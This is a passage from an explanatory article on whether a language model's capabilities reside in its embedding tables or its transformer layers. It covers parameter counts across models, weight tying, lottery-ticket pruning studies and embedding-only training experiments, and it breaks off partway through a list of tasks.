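# Where capability sits in language models: embedding versus non-embedding weights

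## What are embedding and non-embedding weights, and how large is each share?

A large language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Embedding weights are in tables that hold a vector for each token in the model's vocabulary. Non-embedding weights make up the transformer layers, a stack of similar blocks that compute on those vectors. A model's stated size usually includes both kinds. Embedding weights make up almost three quarters of the total in some small models and less than a thousandth in some very large ones.

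People who shrink a model, adapt it, or inspect it from outside with limited access have to choose which weights to work on, so it matters to them which weights, embedding or non-embedding, carry what the model has learned. To answer that, we need to know what each set does and how large it is, and roughly agree on what it would mean for an ability to be located in one set and not the other.

### One token's path through the model

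Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which generate text by repeatedly predicting the next token and appending it to the text. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the model's width is d, the input embedding is a table with V rows of d numbers each. For each token in the text, the input embedding step only fetches the matching row. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (Press, 2025) puts the compute for this step at roughly zero, since a lookup needs no multiplication. A token's row is the same in every context, so "bank" gets one vector whether the sentence is about rivers or loans.

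The vectors then pass through L transformer layers, each with two main parts. In the attention part, three matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The model compares each token's query with its own key and those of earlier tokens, uses the results to weight the corresponding values, and multiplies the weighted sum by a fourth matrix. Only attention moves information between tokens. The feed-forward part handles each position separately. One matrix expands the vector to about four times its width, a nonlinear function acts on it, and another matrix shrinks it back. Skip connections add each part's result to the running vector instead of replacing it, so some of the original table row can remain through the last layer. The model also has normalisation steps, which have very few weights.

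The output embedding, also called the unembedding or output head, sits at the top of the model and multiplies the last vector by a d-by-V matrix to produce one score for every possible next token. A further function converts these scores into probabilities. The common remark that embeddings take little computation is true only of the input table, because every weight in the output matrix is used in every prediction. In Pythia 70M, a small open model, the output embedding needs about 25.8 million multiplications per prediction, compared with 18.9 million for the weight matrices of all six layers.

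A language model's capability cannot sit entirely in its embeddings. Without the layers, the model would compute next-token scores directly from the current token's row in the embedding table. It could learn that "Francisco" often follows "San", but nothing that depends on an earlier word, so any ability that uses context must involve the layers. The embeddings could still hold a lot, since the layers might work on information that the tables supply.

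### One matrix or two

The input and output embedding matrices have the same shape once one is transposed, so a model can use a single matrix for both. This is called weight tying. The practice spread after 2017, when Ofir Press and Lior Wolf showed that it improved predictions and reduced the number of weights in recurrent networks, the type of language model that transformers replaced. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) lists GPT-2, BERT and Google's Gemma among the transformers that adopted it. Many larger models since then, including Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3, keep two separate matrices. The Qwen3 family uses weight tying in models with up to 4 billion parameters, but not in those with 8 billion or more.

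Tying makes one vector per token serve two purposes. At the input, the vector should be a good starting point for the layers. At the output, it has to separate the right next token from tens of thousands of wrong ones. Lopardo and colleagues tested which purpose shapes the tied matrix more. They compared OLMo-1B, which is tied, with a later untied run of the same architecture, fitting the best linear map between the matrices and measuring how well each token's vectors lined up. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the tied matrix scored 0.719 against the untied output embedding and 0.525 against the untied input embedding. Comparing GPT-Neo 2.7B (tied) with Pythia 2.8B (untied) gave 0.637 and 0.507.

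Their explanation is that the output side contributes more to the shared matrix's training. Over the first 1,000 steps, about 70% of the gradient (the correction that training applies to the weights) reached the matrix from that side. When the researchers multiplied the input-side gradient by five, the matrix shifted slightly in the direction they had predicted. Its similarity to the untied input embedding rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the output embedding fell from 0.384 to 0.369. They had one training run per setting, and the two original OLMo runs used different versions of the training data. The matrix's resemblance to an output embedding is reasonably well supported, since it appears in both pairs, but there is less evidence for their explanation of its cause.

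The embedding of a tied model is mostly an output embedding that is also used at the input. Only untied models let researchers remove or freeze the input or output embedding without affecting the other. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) untied every model in their *Pythia* suite, partly because earlier work suggested that this makes interpretability research easier.

In untied models, the two tables also change by different amounts during training. After 20,000 steps of the untied OLMo run, the input vectors still had an average similarity of 0.87 to their random starting values, while the average for the output vectors had fallen to 0.56. The size of this change is a poor measure of how much a table has learned, because a small shift may be enough for the layers to work well. Only a performance test can show whether the input table learned less.

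### Counting the weights

A classic untied transformer with L layers, width d and a vocabulary of V tokens has about 12Ld² non-embedding weights and 2Vd embedding weights. In each layer, attention has four d × d matrices (4d² weights) and the feed-forward part has two d × 4d matrices (8d² weights), for a total of 12d². The input and output embeddings have Vd weights each. Press's count also includes a 4Ld term, which is small enough to ignore here.

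Pythia makes a good check, because its makers at the research group EleutherAI published exact figures. The 70M model has 6 layers and a width of 512:

12 × 6 × 512² = 18,874,368

Biderman and colleagues report 18,915,328 non-embedding weights. Adding the bias and normalisation weights (13d per layer plus 2d after the last one, or 40,960 in all) to the weights in the layers' matrices gives exactly this number. EleutherAI's model page, *pythia-70m-v0*, lists 70,426,624 weights in total. The remaining 51,511,296 are embedding weights, in two tables of 50,304 rows each, and make up 73.1% of the total.

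The 2.8B model has 32 layers and a width of 2,560. By the same formula, its layers have about 2.52 billion weights. Its embeddings have about 258 million, or 9.3% of the total. Lopardo and colleagues report 73.4% and 9.2% for these two models. Their figures differ a little because they divide by the rounded sizes in the models' names and use a vocabulary of 50,257, while the stored tables have slightly more rows.

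The reason for the steep fall is easy to see once the common factor 2d cancels. For an untied model,

embedding share ≈ V / (V + 6Ld)

Embeddings make up a smaller share of larger models because depth and width grow while the vocabulary stays about the same size. They account for half the parameters when V = 6Ld, where V is the vocabulary size, L is the number of layers and d is the model width. The Pythia suite passes that point at around 160 million parameters, and by 12 billion the share is down to about 4%. Tying, which uses one matrix for both the input and output embeddings, changes the halfway point to V = 12Ld and would reduce the share in Pythia 70M from 73% to 58%.

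Model names are inconsistent about whether they count embedding weights. Pythia 70M was called 19M, after its non-embedding count, until EleutherAI renamed the suite in January 2023. Pythia 160M and GPT-Neo 125M have the same architecture and the same number of non-embedding weights, but Pythia's total is larger, mostly because it has a second embedding matrix. Lopardo and colleagues calculate that tying the two matrices would reduce Pythia's total from 162.3 million to 123.7 million. Biderman and colleagues named the Pythia models by total count but recommend the non-embedding count as the measure of size for most analyses. Whether the non-embedding count is also better for predicting performance is a separate dispute about scaling laws.

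Some newer models do not fit the 12Ld² formula. Google's Gemma 3, for example, uses a form of attention that shares some matrices between heads, so published counts are more reliable than counts calculated from the formula. *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* (Lacombe and Kenealy, 2025) gives the split between embedding and non-embedding weights for the smallest model, and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) gives it for the larger ones. Google DeepMind's model card gives the figures for the newer Gemma 4 E2B.

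| Model | Embedding weights | Other weights | Embedding share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 51.5M | 18.9M | 73% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 258M | 2.52B | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 170M | 100M | 63% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 302M | 698M | 30% |
| Gemma 3 27B (without its vision encoder) | 1.42B | 25.6B | 5.2% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.8B, including per-layer tables | 2.3B | 55% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.35B | about 2.8T | 0.08% |

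Within each family, the ordinary embedding share shrinks as models get larger. Across families, it also depends on vocabulary size. Embeddings make up 30% of the weights in Gemma 3 1B and about 20% in Pythia 1B, because Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens is roughly five times as large.

Gemma 4 E2B differs from the other models because it gives every layer its own small vector for each token. These extra lookup tables raise the total from 2.3 billion "effective" parameters to 5.1 billion, though Raschka explains that the amount of computation stays closer to what the smaller figure implies. The 55% share therefore reflects a deliberate choice to put more weights into tables, and doesn't contradict the rule about ordinary embeddings.

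The last row is for Kimi K3, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. In most of its layers, a set of smaller networks called experts replaces the single feed-forward part, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights in total and 104 billion active parameters, which are those used to compute one token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks* lists a vocabulary of 163,840 and a width of 7,168. According to Banerjee's *Kimi K3 for All* (2026), a hobby-scale copy of the model, the released settings leave the embeddings untied, so there are two matrices of that size, which together hold 2.35 billion weights. Even as a share of the active parameters alone, that would be only 2.3%.

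Nearly all the other weights are in the experts. Each of the 92 layers that use experts has 896 routed ones, which work at a reduced width of 3,584 with an inner width of 3,072. If each expert has the usual three matrices of a gated feed-forward network, it has 33 million weights, and the routed experts total 2.72 trillion. The dense formula 12Ld² gives 57 billion weights for a model of this depth and width, about a fiftieth of the real figure. For a model like this, the split between experts and other weights may matter more than the split between embeddings and layers.

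Banerjee's copy of K3 shows how much the embedding share depends on scale. It keeps K3's design and full vocabulary but cuts the width to 1,024 and the total to 1.27 billion weights. The two embedding matrices make up about 26% of the copy's weights, compared with 0.08% of the original's, so findings about embeddings in small models may not carry over to frontier ones. Although K3's embeddings are a tiny share of its weights, they are more than thirty times the size of the whole of Pythia 70M.

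### What it means for a capability to sit somewhere

These counts show where the room is, not what occupies it. To get from one to the other takes a test. Capability here means measured performance on a stated task, such as translating a set of sentences or answering a set of arithmetic questions, and localisation means attributing that performance to particular weights by a stated test. Researchers use five main ones:

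- Remove the part and measure what performance remains, a procedure known as ablation. A drop shows that the trained model relies on the part.
- Train only that part and leave all other weights as they are. If the model reaches the target performance, changing this part is enough, given whatever the other weights already contained.
- Freeze the part and train everything else. If the model then falls short of one trained in full, learning in the frozen part contributed something that the rest could not make up.
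- Swap in the matching part from another model. If the ability comes along, the part carries the relevant difference between the two models.
- Build models in which the part has different sizes and see whether performance follows. If it does, the size of the part predicts the capability, which is still some way from showing that the capability is stored there.

Removal is the easiest test to over-interpret. Setting the input embedding to zero destroys arithmetic, French and every other ability at once, because the layers no longer receive any information about the text. This shows that arithmetic requires the embedding table, without showing that the table stores the ability. A useful removal test needs a comparison, such as the effect of removing an equal number of weights elsewhere or the damage to unrelated tasks. Removal can also miss where information is stored, because if two parts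 hold the same information, removing either one may do no harm. A crude removal can also cause damage of its own by giving later layers inputs unlike any in training.

Removing parts of a model has a great advantage over only observing which parts are active. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) applies this method to Command A+, Cohere's 218-billion-parameter model with 128 experts. The researchers recorded which experts the router favoured, fixed their grouping of the experts in advance, and then masked experts to see what the model lost. Most of the apparent specialisation did not hold up under masking.

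If a model has only embeddings and layers, freezing the embeddings is the same as training only the layers. If the model then performs well, training the layers was enough without training the embeddings, but training only the embeddings might also have worked. The result also depends on what the frozen part contains. A new embedding table can be trained with frozen layers that have random weights or with frozen layers from a fully trained model. In the second case, a good score may be due mostly to what the layers had already learned.

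Two models trained separately can represent the same information along different directions, so swapping weights between them can give one model's layers vectors they cannot use. In the matrices that Lopardo and colleagues compared, the tied OLMo matrix had a similarity of 0.014 to the untied output embedding before any alignment and 0.719 after a linear map. A failed swap may therefore mean only that the parts are incompatible, and the test works best between models that share a common ancestor.

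The size test has a different weakness. Embedding and non-embedding weights usually grow together, since doubling a model's width doubles its embedding weights and quadruples the weights in its layers. Unless researchers deliberately vary the vocabulary or the depth, good performance correlates with more of both, and the correlation can't show which one improved performance.

Three claims underlie the five tests, and people tend to confuse them. Necessity means that the capability fails without the part. Sufficiency means that the part, or learning in it, is enough to produce the capability under stated conditions. Storage capacity is how much the part could hold. The input embedding of Pythia 70M shows how much these can differ. It is necessary for every task but sufficient for hardly any, since it cannot combine two words. It has 25.8 million weights, more than the 18.9 million in all six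 layers together, yet any one token uses only 512 of them. Someone who considered only capacity would therefore place most of the model's abilities in the two embedding tables, while someone who knew only that context must pass through attention would place them in the layers.

Pruning experiments delete a large fraction of a model's weights and usually train the rest. A good score afterwards shows that the remaining weights were enough after further training, but the deleted weights may still have contributed to the original model's performance.

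## Does the advantage of winning subnetworks lie outside the embeddings?

Researchers can often delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without hurting its accuracy. But if they give the remaining sparse network new random weights and train it from the start, it usually learns more slowly and ends up less accurate. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) found that the sparse network trains well if researchers instead reset each remaining weight to the random value it had before the original training.

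Frankle and Carbin proposed that a large network with random weights contains a small subnetwork which, trained alone, can match the full network's accuracy in at most as many training steps. They called this subnetwork a winning ticket because its random starting weights happened to suit training. Let θ₀ be the full network's starting weights, and suppose that network reaches its lowest validation loss (its error on held-out data) at step j, with test accuracy a. A mask assigns one to each weight to keep and zero to each weight to delete. The hypothesis is that some mask with far fewer ones than the network has weights gives a subnetwork that, trained from the same θ₀, reaches its lowest validation loss at step j′ ≤ j, with test accuracy a′ ≥ a.

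In a 2019 experiment on a translation model, winning starting weights helped most clearly when the researchers pruned the transformer layers and left the embeddings unpruned. Because of how researchers find winning subnetworks, this result is much weaker evidence that capability sits in the layers than it looks.

### Finding a winning ticket

The usual method is iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Train a network from random weights, and keep a copy of its weights from the start of training or soon after.
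2. Rank all remaining weights by absolute size and delete the smallest fraction p.
3. Return the surviving weights to their values in the saved copy.
4. Train the sparse network, keeping the deleted weights at zero.
5. Go back to step 2 until enough weights are gone.

Each round removes a fraction p of whatever is left, so the total fraction removed after k rounds is

r = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2, five rounds leave 0.8⁵ = 0.328 of the weights and remove 67%. Ten rounds remove 89%, and twenty remove almost 99%. Finding a ticket with 67% of the weights removed takes five full training runs, and evaluating it takes a sixth. Removing all 67% at once would take only two runs, but Frankle and Carbin found that gradual pruning gives smaller tickets that still match the full network.

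Ranking all the weights together is called global pruning. In their smallest networks, Frankle and Carbin removed the same percentage from each layer, but this worked less well in deeper ones. The first layer of VGG-19, an image network with 20 million weights, has only 1,728 weights, while its last convolutional layer has 2.35 million. Removing 98% of each would leave the first layer with about 35. Global pruning avoids such bottlenecks, but researchers then don't choose how much to remove from each part of the network. In a language model, the number of embedding weights removed depends on how large they are compared with the weights in the layers.

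Late rewinding returns the weights to their values from slightly after the start of training. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) introduced it for deeper image networks, where going back to the beginning did not produce winning tickets. Going back to step 500 for ResNet-18, or step 100 for VGG-19, gave subnetworks that beat the full network. *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) mentions one proposed explanation, that the rewound subnetwork is already in the same region of low error as the fully trained network. Late rewinding makes the lottery comparison less apt because the starting weights no longer depend only on luck.

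To measure how much the starting weights matter, researchers compare a winning ticket with a random ticket, which is equally sparse but starts from random weights. Frankle and Carbin made this comparison on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. With 21% of the weights left, the winning ticket reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times as fast as the same sparse network with new random weights, and was half a percentage point more accurate.

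Frankle and Carbin found that the winning weights moved further during training than the others, so the winning subnetwork's advantage was not that its weights started close to their final values. Good starting weights make a subnetwork easier to train, but they don't seem to contain what it will learn.

### The 2019 translation experiments

Frankle and Carbin had only worked with images. Yu, Edunov and colleagues (2019), in *Playing the Lottery with Rewards and Multiple Languages*, looked for winning tickets in language models and game-playing networks. They could prune up to 90% of the weights in a recurrent language model without noticeably hurting performance. Winning tickets also beat random ones in three simple control games and in many but not all of nine Atari games.

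Yu and colleagues ran their main language experiment on the original 2017 transformer, in which an encoder processes the source sentence and a decoder generates the translation. They trained two sizes, Transformer Base and Transformer Big, on the WMT'14 English–German dataset. They measured BLEU, a score for how closely a translation matches a human reference, on 2014 news articles. They pruned both sizes globally with p = 0.2 and reset the surviving weights to their values after update 1,000 of 50,000. They also defined winning more weakly than the original hypothesis did. A winning ticket had to beat a random ticket of the same size, but it didn't have to match the full network.

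By that standard, both models contained winning tickets. Transformer Big scored 28.9 BLEU with 67% of its weights pruned, 99% of its unpruned score of 29.2. In Transformer Base, which scored 27.6 unpruned, both gradual pruning and late rewinding improved the tickets, and gradual pruning helped more.

By a rough count from the layer sizes, embeddings make up about 28% of the weights in Base and 16% in Big. An encoder layer has about 12d² weights, where d is the width, while a decoder layer has about 16d² because it has a second attention block for the source sentence. Six layers of each make 168d², or 44 million weights in Base (width 512) and 176 million in Big (width 1,024). Yu and colleagues report 210 million weights in total for Big. The remaining 34 million are about right for a single table of 33,000 tokens, so the model probably used weight tying. A table of that length would have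 17 million weights in Base.

### Pruning the layers and sparing the embeddings

Yu and colleagues then repeated the experiment on Transformer Base, but pruned only the attention and feed-forward weights and left the embeddings intact. Random tickets got worse much faster than they had when all weights were eligible for pruning. Winning tickets still performed well, with BLEU falling roughly linearly as pruning increased. They concluded that a network starting from random weights can lose a large fraction of its embedding weights without harm, but very few of its layer weights.

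The part about random tickets is fairly convincing. The two runs used the same model and task, so the extra damage presumably came from taking more weights out of the layers. Deleting 40% of Base's 61 million weights removes about 24 million. The layers lose 40% of their weights if the deletions are spread evenly, but 55% if all the deletions come from the layers. Random tickets did much worse when all the deletions came from the layers, so losing a layer weight seems to hurt their performance more than losing an embedding weight.

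This evidence is still indirect, because the researchers never pruned the embeddings alone. They also didn't report how many embedding weights the global ranking removed, so we can't say how large "a large fraction" is.

Another problem with global pruning is that it applies one cutoff to all matrices, even though their weights differ in typical size for reasons unrelated to importance. A common rule for random starting weights sets their range according to the matrix's shape. In a model of width 512, starting weights can be as large as about 0.077 in an attention matrix but only 0.048 in a feed-forward matrix, so the feed-forward weights are initially more likely to fall below the cutoff. Training changes these sizes, but not necessarily in proportion to how much each weight matters. Embedding vectors for rare tokens could be small simply because they get few updates. Deleting many of them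 might ruin the translation of rare words while hardly changing an average BLEU score.

The results for random tickets don't show on their own that the winning tickets' advantage lies in the layers. The gap between winning and random tickets was widest when only the layers lost weights. But for any given number of deleted weights, that run also pruned the layers more heavily, and starting weights generally matter more under heavier pruning. Frankle and Carbin saw this in VGG-19, which has no token embeddings. With up to 80% of its weights removed, it trained just as well from new random weights as from the original ones. Beyond that, the original weights did much better. So the wider gap in the translation model may reflect how heavily Yu and colleagues pruned the layers, in which case it is little evidence about whether the embeddings' starting weights matter.

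The embeddings may also confound the comparison. Under late rewinding, the winning ticket started with a complete embedding table that had already received 1,000 updates. The description of the control suggests that the random ticket started with a new random table, in which case the two differed in their embeddings as well as their layers. Those 1,000 updates are only 2% of training and may not matter much. A cleaner experiment would combine winning layers with random embeddings, and random layers with winning embeddings, and compare both with the two original tickets.

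Even a perfect version of this experiment would show only which starting weights train well, not where the finished model stores what it has learned. An embedding table could start from unremarkable random values, lose half its weights, and still end up with most of the model's information about individual words.

### Do transformers have winning tickets at all?

A few months before Yu and colleagues, a group at Google looked for winning tickets in a transformer trained on the same English–German data and found none (Gale, Elsen and Hooker, 2019, *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*). They removed between 50% and 98% of the weights, made five masks at each level, and trained five copies of the network from each mask, starting from the original weights. None of these tickets performed as well as models pruned gradually during ordinary training. Networks started from new random weights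 did no better, even with twice as many training steps.

Yu and colleagues replied that Gale and colleagues had pruned in one shot instead of iteratively and hadn't used late rewinding. When Yu and colleagues dropped either iterative pruning or late rewinding, their own tickets got worse, which supports their reply. The two groups also judged success differently. Gale and colleagues wanted tickets to match a model pruned during training, while Yu and colleagues only needed them to beat random tickets, so their results conflict less than they first appear to.

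Brix, Bahar and Ney (2020) helped to separate these explanations in *Successfully Applying the Stabilized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis to the Transformer Architecture*, where they pruned Transformer Base over many rounds on the same task. When they reset the weights to their original values, the tickets did worse than ordinary magnitude pruning at every level of sparsity. With half the weights gone, the tickets scored 25.4 BLEU and magnitude pruning scored 26.4. Resetting the weights to their values at update 25,000 of 500,000 raised the tickets' score to 26.6, and they stayed about level with magnitude pruning until 85% of the weights were gone. Gradual pruning was therefore not enough in this setting without late rewinding. Gale and colleagues seem right about the original hypothesis, and Yu and colleagues about the version with late rewinding.

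The choice of rewinding point mattered surprisingly little. Brix and colleagues got similar results in individual runs when they returned the weights to update 12,500 or 37,500, or continued from the end of training without rewinding. This makes it hard to argue that the very early weights are special compared with weights that have had some training.

Brix and colleagues also tested which property of the starting weights helped. After removing half the weights, they gave all the remaining weights in each matrix the same absolute value but kept their signs. The network scored 26.7, about the same as with the exact values. With random signs it scored 24.6. On this task, most of the benefit of the rewound weights seems to have come from their signs. Other researchers found that signs were not enough in larger image networks, and Brix and colleagues could not explain the difference.

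Training settings can also create or remove winning tickets. *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) found that winning tickets in ResNet-20, a small image network, clearly outperformed random tickets at low learning rates (small steps in training). This advantage disappeared at a learning rate of 0.1, which gave a better full network. Longer training also widened the gap between the ticket and the full network. At a learning rate of 0.005, the ticket reached 87.1% accuracy and the full network 88.0% after about 78 passes through the data, compared with 87.4% and 89.6% after 160 passes. Some published tickets may therefore have matched their full networks only because those networks were poorly trained.

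This is less of a concern with Yu and colleagues' results, because their unpruned models scored higher than those in the original transformer paper. But they ran the layers-only comparison under only one training setup, so we can't tell from it whether the gap would change with a different learning rate.

Gale and colleagues also found some evidence against pruning embeddings heavily. Two of their methods learned during training how many weights to remove from each part of the model. At 90% sparsity, both kept a larger share of the weights in the embeddings, feed-forward matrices and attention output matrices, and removed more from the matrices that produce attention's queries and values. If embedding weights were generally the most dispensable, we'd expect these methods to remove them first. But the learned allocation did not clearly beat removing the same percentage everywhere, so it is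 only weak evidence that the embedding weights were worth keeping. The allocation does suggest that a simple split between embeddings and layers hides large differences within the layers.

### Tickets in pre-trained models

Most people who use language models today start from a model already pre-trained on a large amount of text. Researchers have looked for winning tickets in these models too, but the term then means something different, because the starting weights are the pre-trained ones and contain a great deal of learned information. If a ticket beats a random one, it may be because the random ticket has lost that information.

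Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, studied BERT, a text-classification and question-answering model with 110 million weights. Its 12 layers of width 768 hold about 85 million weights by the formula 12Ld², and most of the other 25 million are embeddings. The researchers repeatedly adapted the model to a task, removed 10% of the remaining weights, and returned the rest to their pre-trained values. Depending on the task, they could remove between 40% and 90% of the weights and still match the full model. Late rewinding brought no notable benefit, which makes sense if its purpose is to supply partly trained weights, since BERT's starting weights were already trained.

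On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a winning subnetwork with 70% of the weights removed scored 82.6%, against 82.4% for full BERT. Removing the same number of weights at random gave 67.5%, and keeping the subnetwork's mask but starting from random weights gave 61.0%. Shuffling the pre-trained weights within each layer gave 70.1%. Both the choice of weights and their pre-trained values mattered. But the random starting weights replaced the embeddings and the layers together, so we can't tell from these controls which part the subnetwork needed more.

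Tickets found for one task usually did worse on others. However, Chen and colleagues found an exception using BERT's own pre-training task, filling in hidden words. With 70% of the weights removed, this ticket did as well on each of the other tasks as a ticket found for that task. Of these results, it comes closest to a general-purpose subnetwork, but Chen and colleagues pruned all parts of the model and did not analyse the embeddings separately.

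In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) did not prune the embeddings because they were interested in the layers. In one experiment they deleted individual small weights, and in another, whole attention heads (the parallel units within attention) and whole feed-forward blocks. When deleting individual weights, they could remove about half of the layers' weights while keeping at least 90% of BERT's performance. Further training then mostly brought the subnetworks back to the full model's level.

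The results for whole heads and blocks make it harder to say where the advantage lies. After further training, randomly selected subnetworks mostly performed about as well as the carefully chosen ones. Even "bad" subnetworks, built mainly from the parts that pruning had rejected, averaged 0.67 across nine language tasks, about the same as older recurrent models. A randomly pruned BERT with random weights averaged 0.52, compared with 0.42 for always guessing the most common answer. Pruning also kept different heads when the researchers changed only the random starting weights of the final classifier. Agreement between five runs was between 0.15 and 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

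In pre-trained BERT, useful information is spread widely enough through the layers that many different subsets of the weights work. A winning ticket is only one of these subsets, so it cannot be used to locate the ability. Layers also appear able to lose many more weights without serious harm when they start from pre-trained values than when they start from random ones.

None of these studies repeated the main comparison behind the 2019 result, between pruning everything and pruning only the layers. The Gale and Brix studies used the 2017 translation model, and the other two used BERT, which reads text but isn't designed to generate it. They don't show whether random tickets would collapse the same way in a modern decoder-only model such as Llama, where embeddings are usually a much smaller share of the weights.

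### Eighteen token vectors

One study applied the lottery idea to modern decoders, and its result suggests that the advantage may lie in the embeddings. In *KS-Lottery*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) adapted LLaMA-7B to translation by training only the embedding vectors of 18 tokens, which hold about 74,000 weights, or 0.001% of the model. The model's average score matched the score from fine-tuning (further training) all 7 billion weights.

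The ticket here is the small set of weights that the researchers allow to change, and they freeze the other weights instead of pruning them. To find the ticket, they first fine-tuned the whole input embedding table on 10,000 sentence pairs with everything else frozen. They then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to pick out the tokens whose vectors had changed most.

The test treats the 4,096 numbers in a token's vector as a sample from some distribution. For any value x, we can calculate what fraction of those numbers is at or below x, both before and after fine-tuning. The test statistic D is the largest difference between these two fractions at any x. A token belongs to the ticket if D is above the threshold

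τ(α) = c(α) √(2/d)

where d is the length of the vector and α is the significance level, the chance of selecting a token whose distribution hasn't really changed. At α = 0.05, c is about 1.36, so the threshold for LLaMA-7B is about 0.03. A token passes if the two fractions differ by more than three percentage points somewhere.

The test ignores the order of the numbers in a vector. If fine-tuning rearranged them, D would be exactly zero, even though the vector would now have a completely different effect on the layers.

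Yuan and colleagues tested their tickets in two ways. In partial tuning, they trained only the selected vectors of the original model. In partial transfer, they copied the selected vectors from the model with the fine-tuned embedding table into the original model, with no further training. The table gives average scores on a variant of BLEU for translation from English into Romanian, Spanish, German and Catalan.

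| What changes | LLaMA-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 4.6 | 14.0 |
| All weights | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| Whole embedding table | 29.0 | 34.0 |
| Small ticket, partial tuning | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Small ticket, partial transfer | 23.4 | 30.5 |
| Random tokens, same number as small ticket | 0.1 | 16.4 |
| Larger ticket, partial tuning | 31.1 | 31.9 |

In LLaMA, the small ticket has at most 18 tokens, while the larger ones have up to 800. In Mistral, the small ticket has at most 169 and the larger ones up to 180. Individual results differ from the averages. LLaMA's small ticket beat full fine-tuning in Spanish, German and Catalan, but scored 20.7 in Romanian, compared with 28.3 for full fine-tuning. In Mistral, the small ticket scored 3.5 points below full fine-tuning.

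The comparison with full fine-tuning is also not quite fair. The researchers used a learning rate of 0.00002 and three passes through the data for full fine-tuning, but 0.01 and five passes for partial tuning. Training only a few vectors may well need a higher rate, but full fine-tuning might have scored higher with more passes or better settings. The random tokens are a weak control because training them damaged the model, lowering LLaMA's score from 4.6 to 0.1.

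Partial tuning and partial transfer both test whether changing the selected vectors is sufficient, although Yuan and colleagues describe partial transfer as a test of necessity. Their better evidence on necessity comes from freezing the selected vectors and training the rest of the embedding table. Freezing a few did little harm, but training collapsed as they froze more, even though the total stayed below 1,000 of the 32,000 tokens. This shows that embedding-only fine-tuning depends on changing those tokens' vectors. Full fine-tuning might not, because it can also change the layers.

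The researchers also give a mathematical guarantee. If the vectors outside the ticket change little enough compared with the model's confidence in its top prediction, leaving them at their old values should not change that prediction. For partial tuning, the guarantee assumes that the selected vectors end up with the same values as they would if the whole table were trained. It covers only matching a model with a fine-tuned embedding table, so the claim about matching full fine-tuning is based on the experiments.

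The 18 tokens for Catalan included "the", "of", "and", "to", the comma, the full stop and the line break. These are some of the most common tokens in text, and training the most frequent tokens worked almost as well as training those chosen by the statistical test. These 18 vectors are very unlikely to hold a Catalan vocabulary. More plausibly, LLaMA could already translate into Catalan to some extent but rarely did so when asked. Common tokens appear in almost every input, so changing their vectors can influence how the layers process nearly any sentence. If so, the knowledge of Catalan was already in the frozen weights, which include all of the layers.

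On this reading, the result is compatible with the 2019 one. Yu and colleagues tested which weights an untrained model could do without while it learned to translate, whereas Yuan and colleagues tested how little they needed to change in a model already trained on an enormous amount of text. A small change to the embeddings can be enough when the layers already have the relevant ability, but we can infer little from this about what would happen if the layers had to learn it.

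There is also less evidence for tasks other than translation. In an earlier version of *KS-Lottery*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA on general English instructions and tested it on multilingual reasoning, mathematics and inference. Average scores were 33.1 after full fine-tuning and 32.7 after training only the selected vectors. But the original model's scores on the same tests average 32.3, so full fine-tuning produced hardly any improvement for the selected vectors to match.

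Very small tickets are not unique to embeddings either. In *Finding the Dominant Winning Ticket in Pre-Trained Language Models*, Gong, He and colleagues (2022) searched for weights worth fine-tuning across a model's parameter matrices. They got satisfactory performance by training 0.05% of the weights, and the same selection worked across different tasks. If several unrelated small sets of weights can each be enough, finding one in the embedding table does not show that the ability is stored there.

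Yuan and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied their test to the whole model. Full fine-tuning had raised LLaMA's English-to-Catalan score from 5.7 to 34.9, but the test found no significant change in any parameter, including the embeddings. Many small changes had apparently added up to a large improvement. When they instead trained one layer at a time, the test identified a few normalisation weights in each layer, and when they trained the embeddings, it identified some token vectors. The weights that appeared to matter therefore depended on which ones they had trained.

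## How much can each part learn when the other is frozen?

Freezing either the embeddings or the layers before they have learned anything, then training the rest, is a stricter test than tuning a few token vectors in a trained model. When the layers stay random and only the embeddings are trained, a model can learn to add ten-digit numbers perfectly, but it stores facts inefficiently and writes incoherent stories. A model with an arbitrary fixed code in place of its input embedding, and everything else trained, scores a few percentage points below an ordinary model on common benchmarks.

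### Training embeddings around random layers

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, built small GPT-2-style models and froze the transformer layers at random values. They trained only the input embedding, the output embedding and a table of positional embeddings, which holds one vector for each position in the text. The model adds each token's vector to the vector for its position before the first layer. The input and output embeddings did not share weights.

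Let E stand for the two input tables, F for the layers and U for the output embedding. Ordinary training adjusts all three to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens; E, F, U)

Embedding-only training adjusts E and U and leaves F at its random starting values. If it succeeds, the random layers must already compute something that gives the right answer once the inputs and outputs are suitably encoded.

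Zhong and Andreas chose four tasks:

- Modular addition: add two numbers between 0 and 198 and give the remainder after division by 199. The models trained on 95% of the possible pairs and faced the other 5% in the test.
- Needle in a haystack: read up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then give the value that followed a particular marker.
- Decimal addition: add two ten-digit numbers, with the digits in reverse order.
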